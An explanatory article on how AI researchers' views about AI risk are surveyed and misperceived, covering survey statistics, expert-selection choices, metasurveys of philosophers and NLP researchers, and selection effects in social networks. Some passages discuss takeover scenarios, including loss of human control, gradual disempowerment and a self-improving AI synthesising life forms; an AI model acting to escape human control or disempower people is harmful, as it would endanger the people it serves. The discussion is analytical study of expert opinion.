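# Perceived expert disagreement and how to read surveys of AI researchers

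## What is expert disagreement, and how can it be misperceived?

Expert disagreement is a division of opinion among people who know a field well. Perceived disagreement is the division an observer believes exists among them, and it may be larger or smaller than the real one. The difference matters in practice for artificial intelligence (AI). Nobody has a settled method for working out when machines will match people at every task, or whether the technology could end humanity, so legislators, journalists and the public rely on researchers' opinions, though they often have opposite impressions of what those opinions are.

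In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at two leading AI companies, OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that the developers of AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) brought his claim to a wide readership. Katja Grace, who leads a recurring survey of AI researchers at the research project AI Impacts, describes the opposite generalization in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. She writes that people have often assumed or stated that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, meaning a risk to humanity's survival or its long-term future. Some insiders do find the worry funny. When the BBC asked people who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind about the latest warnings, the replies included "Lol" and "Haaaaaa", according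 to Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të zhdukë njerëzimin*, an Albanian account of the BBC's reporting.

Both impressions existed well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, explain that they polled experts in 2012 and 2013 because some people saw significant risks from superintelligent AI within a few decades, while others ignored the issue or considered it science fiction.

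### Beliefs about AI and beliefs about researchers

A first-order belief is what a person thinks about the matter itself, for example the chance that AI causes human extinction. A second-order belief is what a person thinks others think. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, stated a first-order belief when he answered Coxon by putting the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, and that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed the two statements together, but Marks, like Coxon, was reporting on other people, so his statement is a second-order belief, one person's estimate of what a group thinks.

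Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the forecast but takes Coxon's testimony seriously, because Coxon spent about three years inside the two companies and was in a position to describe thinking that is common there, though presumably not universal. Even if the testimony is accurate, "believe that it could" does not specify a probability. A colleague who puts the chance at 1% can agree with it as readily as one who puts it at 60%. A single worried researcher is enough to refute the claim that nobody worries, but this does not show whether a handful of researchers worry or most of the field does.

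Professional forecasters have mixed up the two levels too. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its standing panel of AI experts, to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had most closely followed a "rapid" progress scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute's report at first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated it on his blog as "only a 23% chance". The institute restored the question's wording after the critic titotal objected, as a commenter noted under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The correction matters because panelists with very different beliefs can give the same answer. One panelist might answer 23% because they are sure that 23% of their colleagues will pick the rapid scenario and the rest a slower one, while thinking rapid progress unlikely. Another might answer 23%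 because they see a 23% chance of progress so fast that every colleague will acknowledge it, and otherwise expect none of them to.

### Median, mean and spread

Suppose that 100 researchers each put the chance of some catastrophe at 5%. In a second group of 100, 50 say 0% and 50 say 10%. The mean, which is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, is 5% in both groups. The median, which is the middle answer when they are ordered from lowest to highest, is also 5% in both. In the second group it falls halfway between 0% and 10%, although nobody gave that answer. The mean and median therefore don't show that the first group agrees while the second is split between researchers who consider the catastrophe impossible and researchers who give it a 10% chance. A measure of spread distinguishes the groups. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between an answer and the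 mean, is zero in the first group and five percentage points in the second.

The mean can be much higher than the median when a minority gives very high answers. If 90 people say 5% and ten say 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. Two journalists could then report the same survey correctly, one with a figure almost three times the other's.

Disagreement between people is also easy to confuse with the uncertainty each of them feels. If 100 researchers all give an event a 50% chance, they agree completely, though each is unsure whether it will happen. The mean is still 50% if half say 0% and half say 100%, but then every researcher is certain and the field is as divided as it can be. Real answers contain both disagreement and uncertainty, which makes labels such as "optimist" and "doomer" misleading. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*,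 report that 68.3% of the researchers they surveyed thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Almost half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

### What "experts disagree" can mean

The phrase covers at least four situations: researchers may give different probabilities, use different definitions, set different priorities, or want different things done.

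The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts whether advanced AI would, before 2050, cause humanity's extinction or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. Because they all got the same question, definition and date, their disagreement was almost purely about probabilities. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg answered 60 to 80%, that others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and that some thought too little is known for any estimate. It would be a mistake to count this last group as sceptics, because declining to give a number can express much the same view as giving a rough one. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate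 and one of the founders of deep learning, told the BBC both that "nobody knows how to estimate it" and that 10% within a decade seemed not unreasonable.

Definitions can hide disagreement or create it. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* sets Hinton's 10% estimate beside another 10% estimate, from more than 270 experts in a report published by the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Hinton was talking about the death of all humans. The 270 experts were estimating the chance, within five years and without further safeguards, of more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, a threshold that a bad financial accident could cross. The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which Ghaffary calls "poorly defined and heavily debated" in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, can create disagreement. In a small online poll of 103 researchers by the outlet Cybernews,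 22.3% said that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll's definition required only a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. A researcher could say that such a system exists and still expect machines that beat people at everything to be decades away.

People who accept the same facts can have different priorities. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, more than half of the respondents called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field, and more than half rated it harder than other problems in AI. But in general, they did not think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, ranks a different danger first, "capture and centralized control of AI" (quoted in TVW's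 *The AI Regulation Debate*, 2026), because he thinks AI will come to mediate what people read and hear.

Experts can agree on one policy question and disagree on another. In the same survey, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it has. But when asked what speed of progress would make them most hopeful for humanity, about 35% preferred slower, 38% faster and 27% the current pace. An observer who asked only one of these questions would see either broad consensus or deep division. People can also agree on a policy without agreeing on how likely a disaster is. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement requesting that the US government support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatures are good evidence of a shared request, but the statement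 refers only to "a real risk" that progress outruns human control and gives no probability, so it is poor evidence for any particular estimate of doom.

### Who counts as an expert

All such findings depend on who was asked. Authors at AI conferences know the methods and have watched them improve. Staff at frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, see systems before the public does. Safety specialists have spent the most time on the arguments about catastrophe. Superforecasters have practice at assigning probabilities to events, and tournament organisers select them for their record of accurate forecasts rather than their knowledge of the subject.

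The choice of whom to survey can change the answer by years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares three groups' forecasts of when an AI model will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037.

Deciding who belongs in a group of experts also takes judgment. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) lists surveys of AI experts separately from surveys of safety and governance experts. One survey of the second kind was sent to about 117 people who work on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. They worked at places such as OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Concern about the risk often brings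 people to that work, so a high average among them is unsurprising, but it does not show that they are wrong. People can also be mislabelled as experts. According to the same page, the organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament invited Zach Stein-Perlman as an AI expert, which he was not.

No group has proven expertise in predicting human extinction, which has never happened. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". Superforecasters earned their records on other questions, whose outcomes are known. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* also argues that most insiders who expect doom know very little about the fields they imagine it coming from.

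The objection has some force when it is applied to specific routes to disaster. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, suggests that a self-improving AI might synthesise its own life forms in an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, replies that sequence, temperature and ordering all have to be right and that the attempt would more likely fail. Xing is plainly the better guide on the biology. But Soares's argument concerns a machine far more capable than any microbiologist, and Xing has no more data than anyone else about what such a machine could work out. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, would object to the whole exchange before it reached the biology, because she says scientific claims have to be open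 to disproof. The experts' dispute is therefore partly about which expertise counts.

### The terms that the surveys use

Much of the evidence on researchers' views comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), for which AI Impacts surveyed authors at leading AI venues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest edition. Three of the survey's terms recur in almost every public argument about what AI researchers believe.

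High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks for which being human is an inherent advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. They are also told to consider feasibility, not adoption, so HLMI could exist even if no employer had adopted it.

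Full automation of labour (FAOL) applies the same test to occupations. It arrives when, for any occupation, somebody could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than people. The survey again asks about feasibility, not adoption, but readers miss this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report for decision-makers, says FAOL requires "not just capability but also economic deployment". Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents may have read the question the same way, which is one possible reason why researchers expect FAOL so much later than HLMI.

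Respondents to the extinction-or-disempowerment question estimate the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each sees one of three versions, which cover future AI advances causing that outcome at any time, future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years, and human inability to control advanced AI systems causing it. Disempowerment leaves people alive. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* describes one form, "enfeeblement", in which humans gradually cede control to machines until they can no longer define or even understand their own destiny. Each respondent must judge whether that is as bad as extinction, and readers can't tell from the answers how much of anyone's 5% or 10% stands for literal death. AI Impacts concedes that the share may be low and that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading shorthand.

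People repeat the shorthand anyway. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that the median view in the AI Impacts survey was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". In the 2023 edition, the version of the question about loss of control had a median of 10%, and the other two had medians of 5%. A viewer who took Scher at his word would believe that the typical researcher sees a 10% chance of everybody dying, but researchers were not asked that question in any of the three versions.

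## How well do researchers know what their colleagues think?

Jacob Coxon and Samuel Marks were describing people they had worked with, and readers tend to give an insider's account of a field more weight than an outsider's. A survey can test whether insiders deserve that extra weight by asking members of a field for their own opinions and for predictions of their colleagues' answers, then comparing the predictions with the actual answers. Philosophers took such a survey in 2009, and researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that works on human language, took one in 2022. Both groups misjudged their colleagues badly on some questions and came close on others.

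### Received wisdom among philosophers

The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers invited all 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading departments to take positions on thirty classic questions, and 931 did. They then ran a "metasurvey", in which respondents estimated what percentage of that faculty would take each position. Of the invited faculty, 216 completed it.

*What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2013) gives a practical reason for asking how well researchers know their colleagues' views. Every field has some received wisdom, meaning views that a writer can use as premises without arguing for them. The paper suggests that these are more likely to be the views most members think the majority holds than the views the majority actually holds. In its example, a philosopher accepts the analytic-synthetic distinction, which separates statements that are true by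 meaning alone from statements that are true because of how the world is. Appealing to the distinction would strengthen her article, but she leaves it out because she thinks a large majority of her colleagues reject it. If a large majority in fact accept it, her false belief about their views has made her article worse by her own standards.

In the PhilPapers survey, philosophers on average expected their colleagues to split evenly on the analytic-synthetic distinction, but 71% of those who took a side accepted it. They expected 68% to call aesthetic value subjective, and 46% did. Across all the questions, individual estimates were off by an average of 14.8 percentage points. The group expected the wrong view to lead on four of the thirty questions and underestimated the majority on another 19. Long experience doesn't seem to have helped, since the strongest correlate of accuracy was a later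 year of birth. Some of the error may be due to carelessness, because there was no reward for predicting well. In *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*, Bourget and Chalmers say they considered a prize for the best predictor but did not want to encourage guessing by people who had no idea.

### The NLP Community Metasurvey

In May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues repeated the exercise in their own field, NLP (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2023). Respondents chose whether to agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree with 32 contestable statements. There was no neutral option, and the instructions told people with even a slight leaning to pick a side, so "agreement" includes many who were nearly undecided. After each group of statements, respondents predicted what percentage of the field would agree or weakly agree.

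For this survey, the field meant everyone who had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional body. That came to 6,323 people. The survey received 480 complete responses, but the published results cover only the 327 from this group, about 5% of its members.

The organisers recruited respondents by posting on Twitter, writing to the ACL's members, handing out flyers and stickers at its 2022 conference, and offering to give $10 to charity for each response. They also wrote personally to 568 prolific authors, according to the preprint (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022). Twitter was the most common route, named by 37% of respondents. The resulting sample heavily overrepresented the United States, where 58% of respondents lived, compared with 35% of ACL members. Only 8% lived in Asia and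 the Pacific, compared with 26% of ACL members, and an attempt to reach researchers in China through WeChat brought in few. Academics made up 73% of the sample.

The table compares actual agreement, among those who took a side, with the average prediction.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
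| Understanding AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) | 88% | 65% |
| NLP researchers should give more priority to insights from relevant sciences, such as sociolinguistics | 82% | 53% |
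| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| Some model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
| Explicit linguistic structure will be necessary for some important problems | 50% | 38% |

Respondents made their largest error on the scaling statement, predicting nearly three times as much agreement as there was. The statement's wording is extreme, since it covers "any important real-world problem" in NLP and allows only established techniques, so researchers could reject it and still expect a great deal from larger models. But respondents were predicting agreement with that same wording.

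The predictions are less precise than they look in the table. Respondents could choose only one of five ranges (0–20%, 20–40% and so on up to 100%), and Michael and colleagues counted each choice as the midpoint of its range. If everyone had chosen the correct range for the scaling statement, the average prediction would have been 10%, seven points below the actual figure. For the AGI statement it would have been 50%, eight points below. The average prediction for the AGI statement was 56%, close to the actual 58%, only because some people chose a range that was too high. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but rounding cannot explain errors of 20 or 30 points.

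Random guessing would also have produced an average of 50%, because the five midpoints average to 50%. The matches on AGI and language understanding, where the average predictions were near 50%, are therefore weaker evidence for Michael and colleagues' conclusion that the field knows these subjects are controversial, though they may be right. The match on nuclear-level catastrophe is better evidence of knowledge, because both the actual share and the prediction are well below 50%.

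Individual respondents were also further off than the averages suggest. The preprint groups respondents by how confident they felt in their predictions. The "completely confident" group missed by 20.9 points on average, the most of any group, and the "slightly confident" group missed by 18.5, the least. These differences are small and mostly not statistically significant, but they show no sign that more confident respondents predicted their colleagues' views more accurately.

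### Why the predictions missed

NLP researchers usually thought their field was more divided than it was, as the philosophers had on most of their questions. The average prediction was too low on all 14 statements that more than 60% of respondents accepted, and too high on all six that fewer than 40% accepted.

Michael and colleagues offer two explanations for this pattern. Social media, for example, may amplify controversy, so that disagreement looks more common to researchers than it is. Or respondents may have been unsure, and people who are unsure of a percentage tend to guess near the middle. The second explanation cannot account for everything. Three statements, including the one on linguistic structure, divided respondents almost exactly in half, so guesses near the middle would have been close to correct, but the average prediction was below 40%.

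How the organisers chose the statements probably contributed too, because they wanted issues on which researchers publicly disagreed. One organiser, replying to a comment under *Survey of NLP Researchers*, adds that pilot testers nudged the wording towards framings that seemed controversial or up for debate. Some statements chosen because they look divisive will turn out to be less divisive than they look. The survey is therefore good evidence that researchers misjudge particular disputes, but it doesn't show that they overestimate disagreement in general. It also leaves out questions the field wrongly considers settled.

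Other explanations apply only to individual questions. Many more respondents called most of the field's research dubious than respondents had predicted. The preprint suggests that these critics may not share their views publicly, or that colleagues hear them but assume they are an unrepresentative few. On the question about linguistic structure, 65% of women and 42% of men agreed. The average prediction of 38% was much closer to the men's figure, possibly because respondents pictured a typical colleague as a man.

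Some of the predictions may also have been right, and the sample unrepresentative. Respondents were predicting the answers of the whole target group, but the organisers could score them only against the 5% who replied. Academics dominated the sample, so an accurate prediction for a field with more industry researchers would have counted as an error. Michael and colleagues could check this for the statement on interdisciplinary work, which 85% of academics and 68% of industry researchers agreed with. Both figures are well above the predicted 53%, so a different mix of the two groups could not explain the whole gap unless the people who replied also differed from their own colleagues in academia or industry.

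Vague wording makes it hard to know what the 36% believed, but it matters less for comparing respondents' answers with their predictions of colleagues' answers. "Plausible" can mean likely or merely not impossible. In the feedback on nuclear-level catastrophe, some respondents dismissed the idea that anyone would hand an AI the "big red button", while others thought that a mistake by an AI serving as a minor indicator could be disastrous in a tense enough standoff. Michael and colleagues argue that the comparison remains meaningful because the same problems affect the predictions. That is reasonable as long as respondents assumed their colleagues would read the statement much as they did.

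Wrong predictions about colleagues' views may even be useful. Michael and colleagues mention a rule that Prelec and others proposed in 2017 for getting better answers from a crowd. The rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, whether or not it has a majority. It beats majority voting on factual questions whose answer only a well-informed minority knows. On scaling, it would select the sceptics' answer, because 83% of respondents rejected the statement and they had expected only 53% to do so. But the rule's record on forecasts is more mixed, and Michael and colleagues do not treat the surprisingly popular answers as true.

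### What each side thinks the other believes

People can misjudge why their colleagues hold a view, as well as how many hold it. The 2016 edition of ESPAI has some evidence on this. AI Impacts asked respondents whether they thought they differed from the typical researcher, and to what extent people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. Most of the 118 machine learning researchers who answered the second question thought the concerns were largely due to misunderstandings, and 74 went on to say what the misunderstandings were.

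Grace (2017) sorted their explanations and thought the main ones amounted to a single view. In this view, outsiders do not realise that the few impressive examples they see are a large part of everything the technology can do. Existing systems need very well specified problems and often fail on slight variations, and nobody knows how to make AI general, so human-level AI must be very far away. Grace, who counts herself among the worried, accepted part of this. She thought it would be "truly shocking" if she were right and machine learning researchers were wrong about the state of their own field, and she tentatively concluded that general AI was further off than she had supposed.

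But Grace also suspected that the respondents had misdiagnosed the dispute. She had a weak impression, which the survey did not test, that AI researchers often assume nobody should worry about something decades before it is likely to happen, and so infer that anyone who is worried expects dangerous AI soon. Two people could then agree that human-level AI is forty years away and still argue about whether it is near, when they really disagree about how early to start preparing. The question was also very broad. As Grace points out, "people's concerns" covered both the technical arguments of the computer scientist Stuart Russell and reporters' worries about killer sex robots. A respondent who was thinking of the reporters could attribute the concerns to misunderstanding and still share some of Russell's, and Grace warns that the answers do not imply the respondents were unconcerned.

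A survey of alignment researchers eight years later partly supports her suggestion. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 of them, collected by AE Studio, a company with its own alignment research programme. Most did not expect AGI within five years, even though they worked on the risk. The support is only partial because five years is much less than Grace's "decades". But the respondents also predicted, wrongly, that the alignment community in general did expect AGI within five years. If Grace is right that unworried researchers think worried people expect dangerous AI sooner than they do, the worried seem to make a similar mistake about one another.

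### How alignment researchers see one another

AE Studio recruited nearly all its respondents through a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk at length, and offered to donate $40 for each person who took part. Respondents rated statements of the form "I think X" and later rated "I think the community believes X".

Respondents accurately predicted their colleagues' research preferences, expecting them to be most enthusiastic about testing models for dangerous behaviour and about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and least enthusiastic about theoretical work. But they wrongly predicted that the community would see alignment research and work on making AI more capable as incompatible, when it leaned fairly strongly towards seeing them as compatible. Respondents also overestimated, by a factor of about 2.5, how much their colleagues valued high intelligence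 over qualities such as work ethic and the ability to collaborate.

That last figure is less solid than it seems because respondents had to name the single quality that makes a person most effective. If 30% name intelligence and no other quality gets as many votes, everyone could correctly report that intelligence is the community's leading answer, and the "predicted" share would be 100%. The agree-disagree statements have a similar weakness. If 60% of a community reject a claim, every member may rightly "somewhat disagree" that the community believes it, which makes a modest majority look unanimous. Asking for a percentage, as in the NLP survey, avoids this problem. This kind of exaggeration cannot make a majority look like a minority, so it does not explain why respondents expected the wrong side to lead on AGI timelines and on whether safety and progress conflict.

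People close to the field seem to make similar errors. AE Studio ran a parallel survey of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Respondents expected their community to favour longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority, but *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that opinion was spread fairly evenly, with a slight lean against. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) summarises interviews with 17 safety experts and reports more opposition than expected to standard views, such as the view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. *Community polls on alignment controversies II* began because people the organisers spoke to had very different intuitions about where the community stood.

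Nobody can yet score the Forecasting Research Institute panel's predictions about the "rapid" scenario, because those predictions are about the answers the panel itself will give in 2030.

### Pluralistic ignorance or false consensus?

Psychologists describe two common ways that people misjudge a group. In the false consensus effect, people who hold a view estimate that it is more common than people who reject it do. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately reject something but believe that most of the others accept it, often because everyone keeps quiet and takes the others' silence as agreement. The two can occur together because false consensus is a difference between the two sides' estimates, while pluralistic ignorance is a difference between members' estimates and the group's actual views.

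AE Studio designed its questions to detect false consensus, but the errors it reports look more like pluralistic ignorance. Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years but believed that their colleagues did. In a similar case from the NLP results, 67% of respondents thought most of the field's research was dubious, while the average prediction was that just under half would think so.

The scaling statement comes close to pluralistic ignorance but falls short because the average respondent still expected a narrow majority to reject the claim. Those who rejected it must, on average, have greatly overestimated its support. Even if all of the 17% who accepted it predicted the highest range, which counts as 90%, they would contribute only about 15 points to the average prediction of 47%. The 83% who rejected it would have to supply the remaining 32 points, so their own average guess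 must have been at least 38%, more than twice the real support.

It is also unclear whether silence caused the error. Researchers who call most of the field's work dubious are criticising colleagues and future reviewers, which gives them a motive to keep quiet. Doubting that scale solves everything carried no such obvious risk in 2022, and the error there may simply have come from reading a great deal about scaling. In the comments under *Existential risk from AI survey results*, which reports a 2021 survey of people working on AI risk, one respondent recalls putting 65% on outcomes to which they expected reputable peers to give only 10%. They gave their true probabilities because they thought the survey was anonymous, but felt odd doing so. Someone less comfortable might have given a lower number or skipped the survey, leaving one fewer high estimate in the results.

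The philosophers' data do not rule out false consensus, although they seem to count against it. Bourget and Chalmers found that people underestimated the popularity of their own views by 2.5 points on average and overestimated that of opposing views by 1.4. Suppose 80% of a field accepts some view. Those who accept it guess that 70% do, and those who reject it guess 60%. This is false consensus, because the view looks ten points more popular to the people who hold it than to those who don't. Yet those who accept the view underestimate their own side by ten points. Those who reject it think 40% are on their side when only 20% are, so they overestimate theirs by 20. Because the people who accept the view are four times as numerous, people underestimate their own side by four points on average. The average errors in the real data run in the same direction, as one would expect wherever most people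 hold majority views and everyone underestimates majorities.

Another of Bourget and Chalmers's findings hints at false consensus. The philosophers who predicted best tended to hold the views whose support their colleagues most underestimated, such as belief in a priori knowledge (knowledge that does not depend on experience). If holding a view makes it seem more common, its holders will guess higher than colleagues who underestimate its support, and so come closer to the true figure. But the correlations are weak, at about 0.2, and younger philosophers may just have been better informed about current opinion. A proper test would compare the predictions of people on each side of the same question, which the published averages for NLP and alignment researchers don't allow.

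Neither effect shows up in the NLP survey's average prediction for catastrophe, which was within a percentage point of the truth. But an average can hide a wide spread of guesses, so members of the field could still have had opposite impressions. Guesses did vary widely on whether governments should regulate NLP systems. The average prediction was 35% agreement, fairly close to the actual 41%, but 31% of respondents predicted that no more than a fifth of the field would agree. They put support for regulation at less than half its actual level, while other people's overestimates brought the average closer to the actual figure.

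## Why do observers form different pictures of the same experts?

The NLP researchers whose guesses about support for regulation varied so widely all worked in the same field, but each had heard from different colleagues. People judge a field from a sample of its opinions, and that sample is almost never random. The resulting distortion is called a selection effect, and a little algebra shows how large it can be.

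### The selection formula

Suppose that a share p of the N researchers in a field hold some view. Over a year, an observer hears from each holder a times on average, and from each of the others b times. The observer therefore hears the view a × pN times and hears something else b × (1 − p)N times. Dividing the first number by the second removes N:

odds of the view among the opinions heard = k × p / (1 − p), where k = a / b

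If a share p of experts hold a view, the true odds of that view are p / (1 − p), the number who hold it divided by the number who don't. The selection ratio, k, is how many times more often the observer hears from an expert who holds the view than from one who doesn't.

If 10% of researchers hold a view, the ratio of holders to non-holders is 1 to 9. If the holders speak six times as often as their colleagues, the ratio among the opinions an observer hears is 6 to 9, and the view makes up 40% of them. If a second observer hears from holders only a sixth as often as from other researchers, the ratio is 1 to 54, and the view makes up less than 2%. The two observers may get these different results even though both listened carefully and remembered correctly.

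With a k of 6, a view sounds like the majority opinion once more than one researcher in seven holds it. Listening for longer doesn't help, because a thousand opinions heard the same way will still be about 40% in favour, and the observer will only become more confident in that figure. Dividing the observed odds by k would correct it, but observers rarely know k.

A large k can also result from several small biases, because the ratios multiply when an opinion passes through several filters. Suppose holders of a view are twice as likely as other experts to be in the observer's circle, 1.5 times as likely to speak if they are in it, and twice as likely to be quoted by editors if they speak. Then k is 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6.

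### Whom one knows and follows

*The Majority Illusion in Social Networks* (Lerman, Yan and Wu, 2015) starts from the friendship paradox, which is that most people have fewer friends than their friends have on average. This happens because somebody with 50 contacts appears in 50 people's circles, while somebody with two contacts appears in only two. A view popular among well-connected people will therefore look more common than it is. Across everyone's contacts combined, k is the average number of contacts among people who hold the view, divided by the average among people who don't.

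Imagine ten researchers, two of them well known. Each of the other eight is in touch with both of the well-known researchers and with one ordinary colleague. If only the two well-known researchers hold a certain view, each of the other eight finds it in two of their three contacts and may conclude that most of the field holds it. The true share is 20%. The two holders, who are not in touch with each other, find it in none of their eight contacts, and each may feel alone. (Here k is 8 ÷ 3, and the formula gives 40%. Everyone's contact lists have 40 entries between them, and 16 of those are holders.)

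Suppose instead that two ordinary colleagues who know each other hold the view. The well-known researchers find it in two of their eight contacts, and the remaining six researchers find it in none of theirs. Almost everyone now has a different impression of how common the view is, although the same number of researchers hold it.

Lerman and colleagues call it a "majority illusion" when many people see a rare trait in most of their contacts. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024) illustrates this with a karate club of 34 members. If eight particular members held an unpopular belief, 24 of the other 26 would see it in at least half of their friends. Lerman and colleagues also simulated networks of 10,000 people in which 5% of people had the trait. In the most uneven networks, where a few people had very many contacts, 60 to 80% of people could see the trait in most of their contacts.

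These results show that the shape of a network can create the illusion, but not how often it does, because Lerman and colleagues assigned the trait themselves instead of recording real opinions. The effect was also weaker in a real co-authorship network of physicists, where well-connected people tended to write with one another. That network is probably the closest match to AI researchers who publish together. Social media, where a few accounts have enormous audiences, is probably closer to the uneven simulations. One condition for the illusion may well hold inside the AI companies. If Samuel Marks is right that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, concern is most common among the people most colleagues know.

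### Who speaks, and who is free to

Researchers who expect a catastrophe have a more urgent reason to speak publicly than colleagues who don't, which pushes k above 1 for the worried group. Pressure from employers and career concerns can push it back down. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained in an open letter that "broad confidentiality agreements" kept them from voicing their concerns. Six of them signed anonymously, The Hill reported. Coxon claims that reputation matters too. In posts reproduced in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), he writes that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press "to sound sensible" but tell him privately that they are afraid.

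Leaving a company removes some of these constraints but can be costly. Coxon gave up his equity when he left Anthropic, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Anonymity also makes it easier to speak, and 267 of the 1,134 people on an early copy of the signatory list of *Pacing the Frontier* signed anonymously.

Pressure can also silence people who aren't worried. At a company whose chief executive has publicly warned about the technology, an employee who finds the warnings silly may prefer not to say so. The overall effect could therefore differ between workplaces, and it is hard to know even whether k is above or below 1 without asking the people who stay quiet.

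### What editors and feeds pick

Coxon's posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). If a researcher read them and disagreed but posted nothing, social media users would not have seen that disagreement.

Observers can also form different pictures because they see different parts of what one person said. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* notes that the line about extinction in Coxon's thread was "the one that traveled". Coxon also wrote in the thread that at OpenAI "many have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", so anyone who read all of it would have learned that, in Coxon's judgment, many people at one of the two companies did not share the concern.

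### Consensus inside a circle, division outside it

Suppose 30% of a field is worried about some danger. In a circle where k is 9, 79% of the opinions a member hears come from worried people. In a circle where k is one ninth, less than 5% do. Members of both circles will think the field largely agrees, but the first circle will think it is worried and the second will think it is not.

The false consensus effect, a cognitive bias (Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, *False Consensus Effect*), may explain part of the difference. But someone without this bias can also overestimate agreement by generalising from an unrepresentative group. Coxon told WIRED that "the consensus is that the next year or two is crunch time for humanity", and said he was quoting colleagues at Anthropic. He may have reported their views accurately, but the colleagues who talked to him about the fate of humanity were not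 a random sample of the company's staff, let alone of AI researchers.

Outsiders are more likely to see exaggerated division, because journalists look for contrast. Suppose that, of 100 researchers, ten put the chance of catastrophe near zero, ten put it above 50%, and 80 are somewhere in between. If reporters are eight times as likely to quote a researcher at either extreme as one in between, the news will carry about 160 quotes from the extremes for every 80 from the middle. Two thirds of the opinions the public reads then come from a fifth of the researchers, and the field looks like two hostile camps. A field can therefore look split from outside even when nearly everybody seems to agree within particular circles.

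### Famous names, extreme numbers and staged pairings

Selection determines which opinions reach an observer. Salience is how readily the observer notices and remembers an opinion, regardless of how many people hold it. Someone could read all 100 answers to a survey, so there was no selection, and a week later remember only a famous name and an estimate of 99%.

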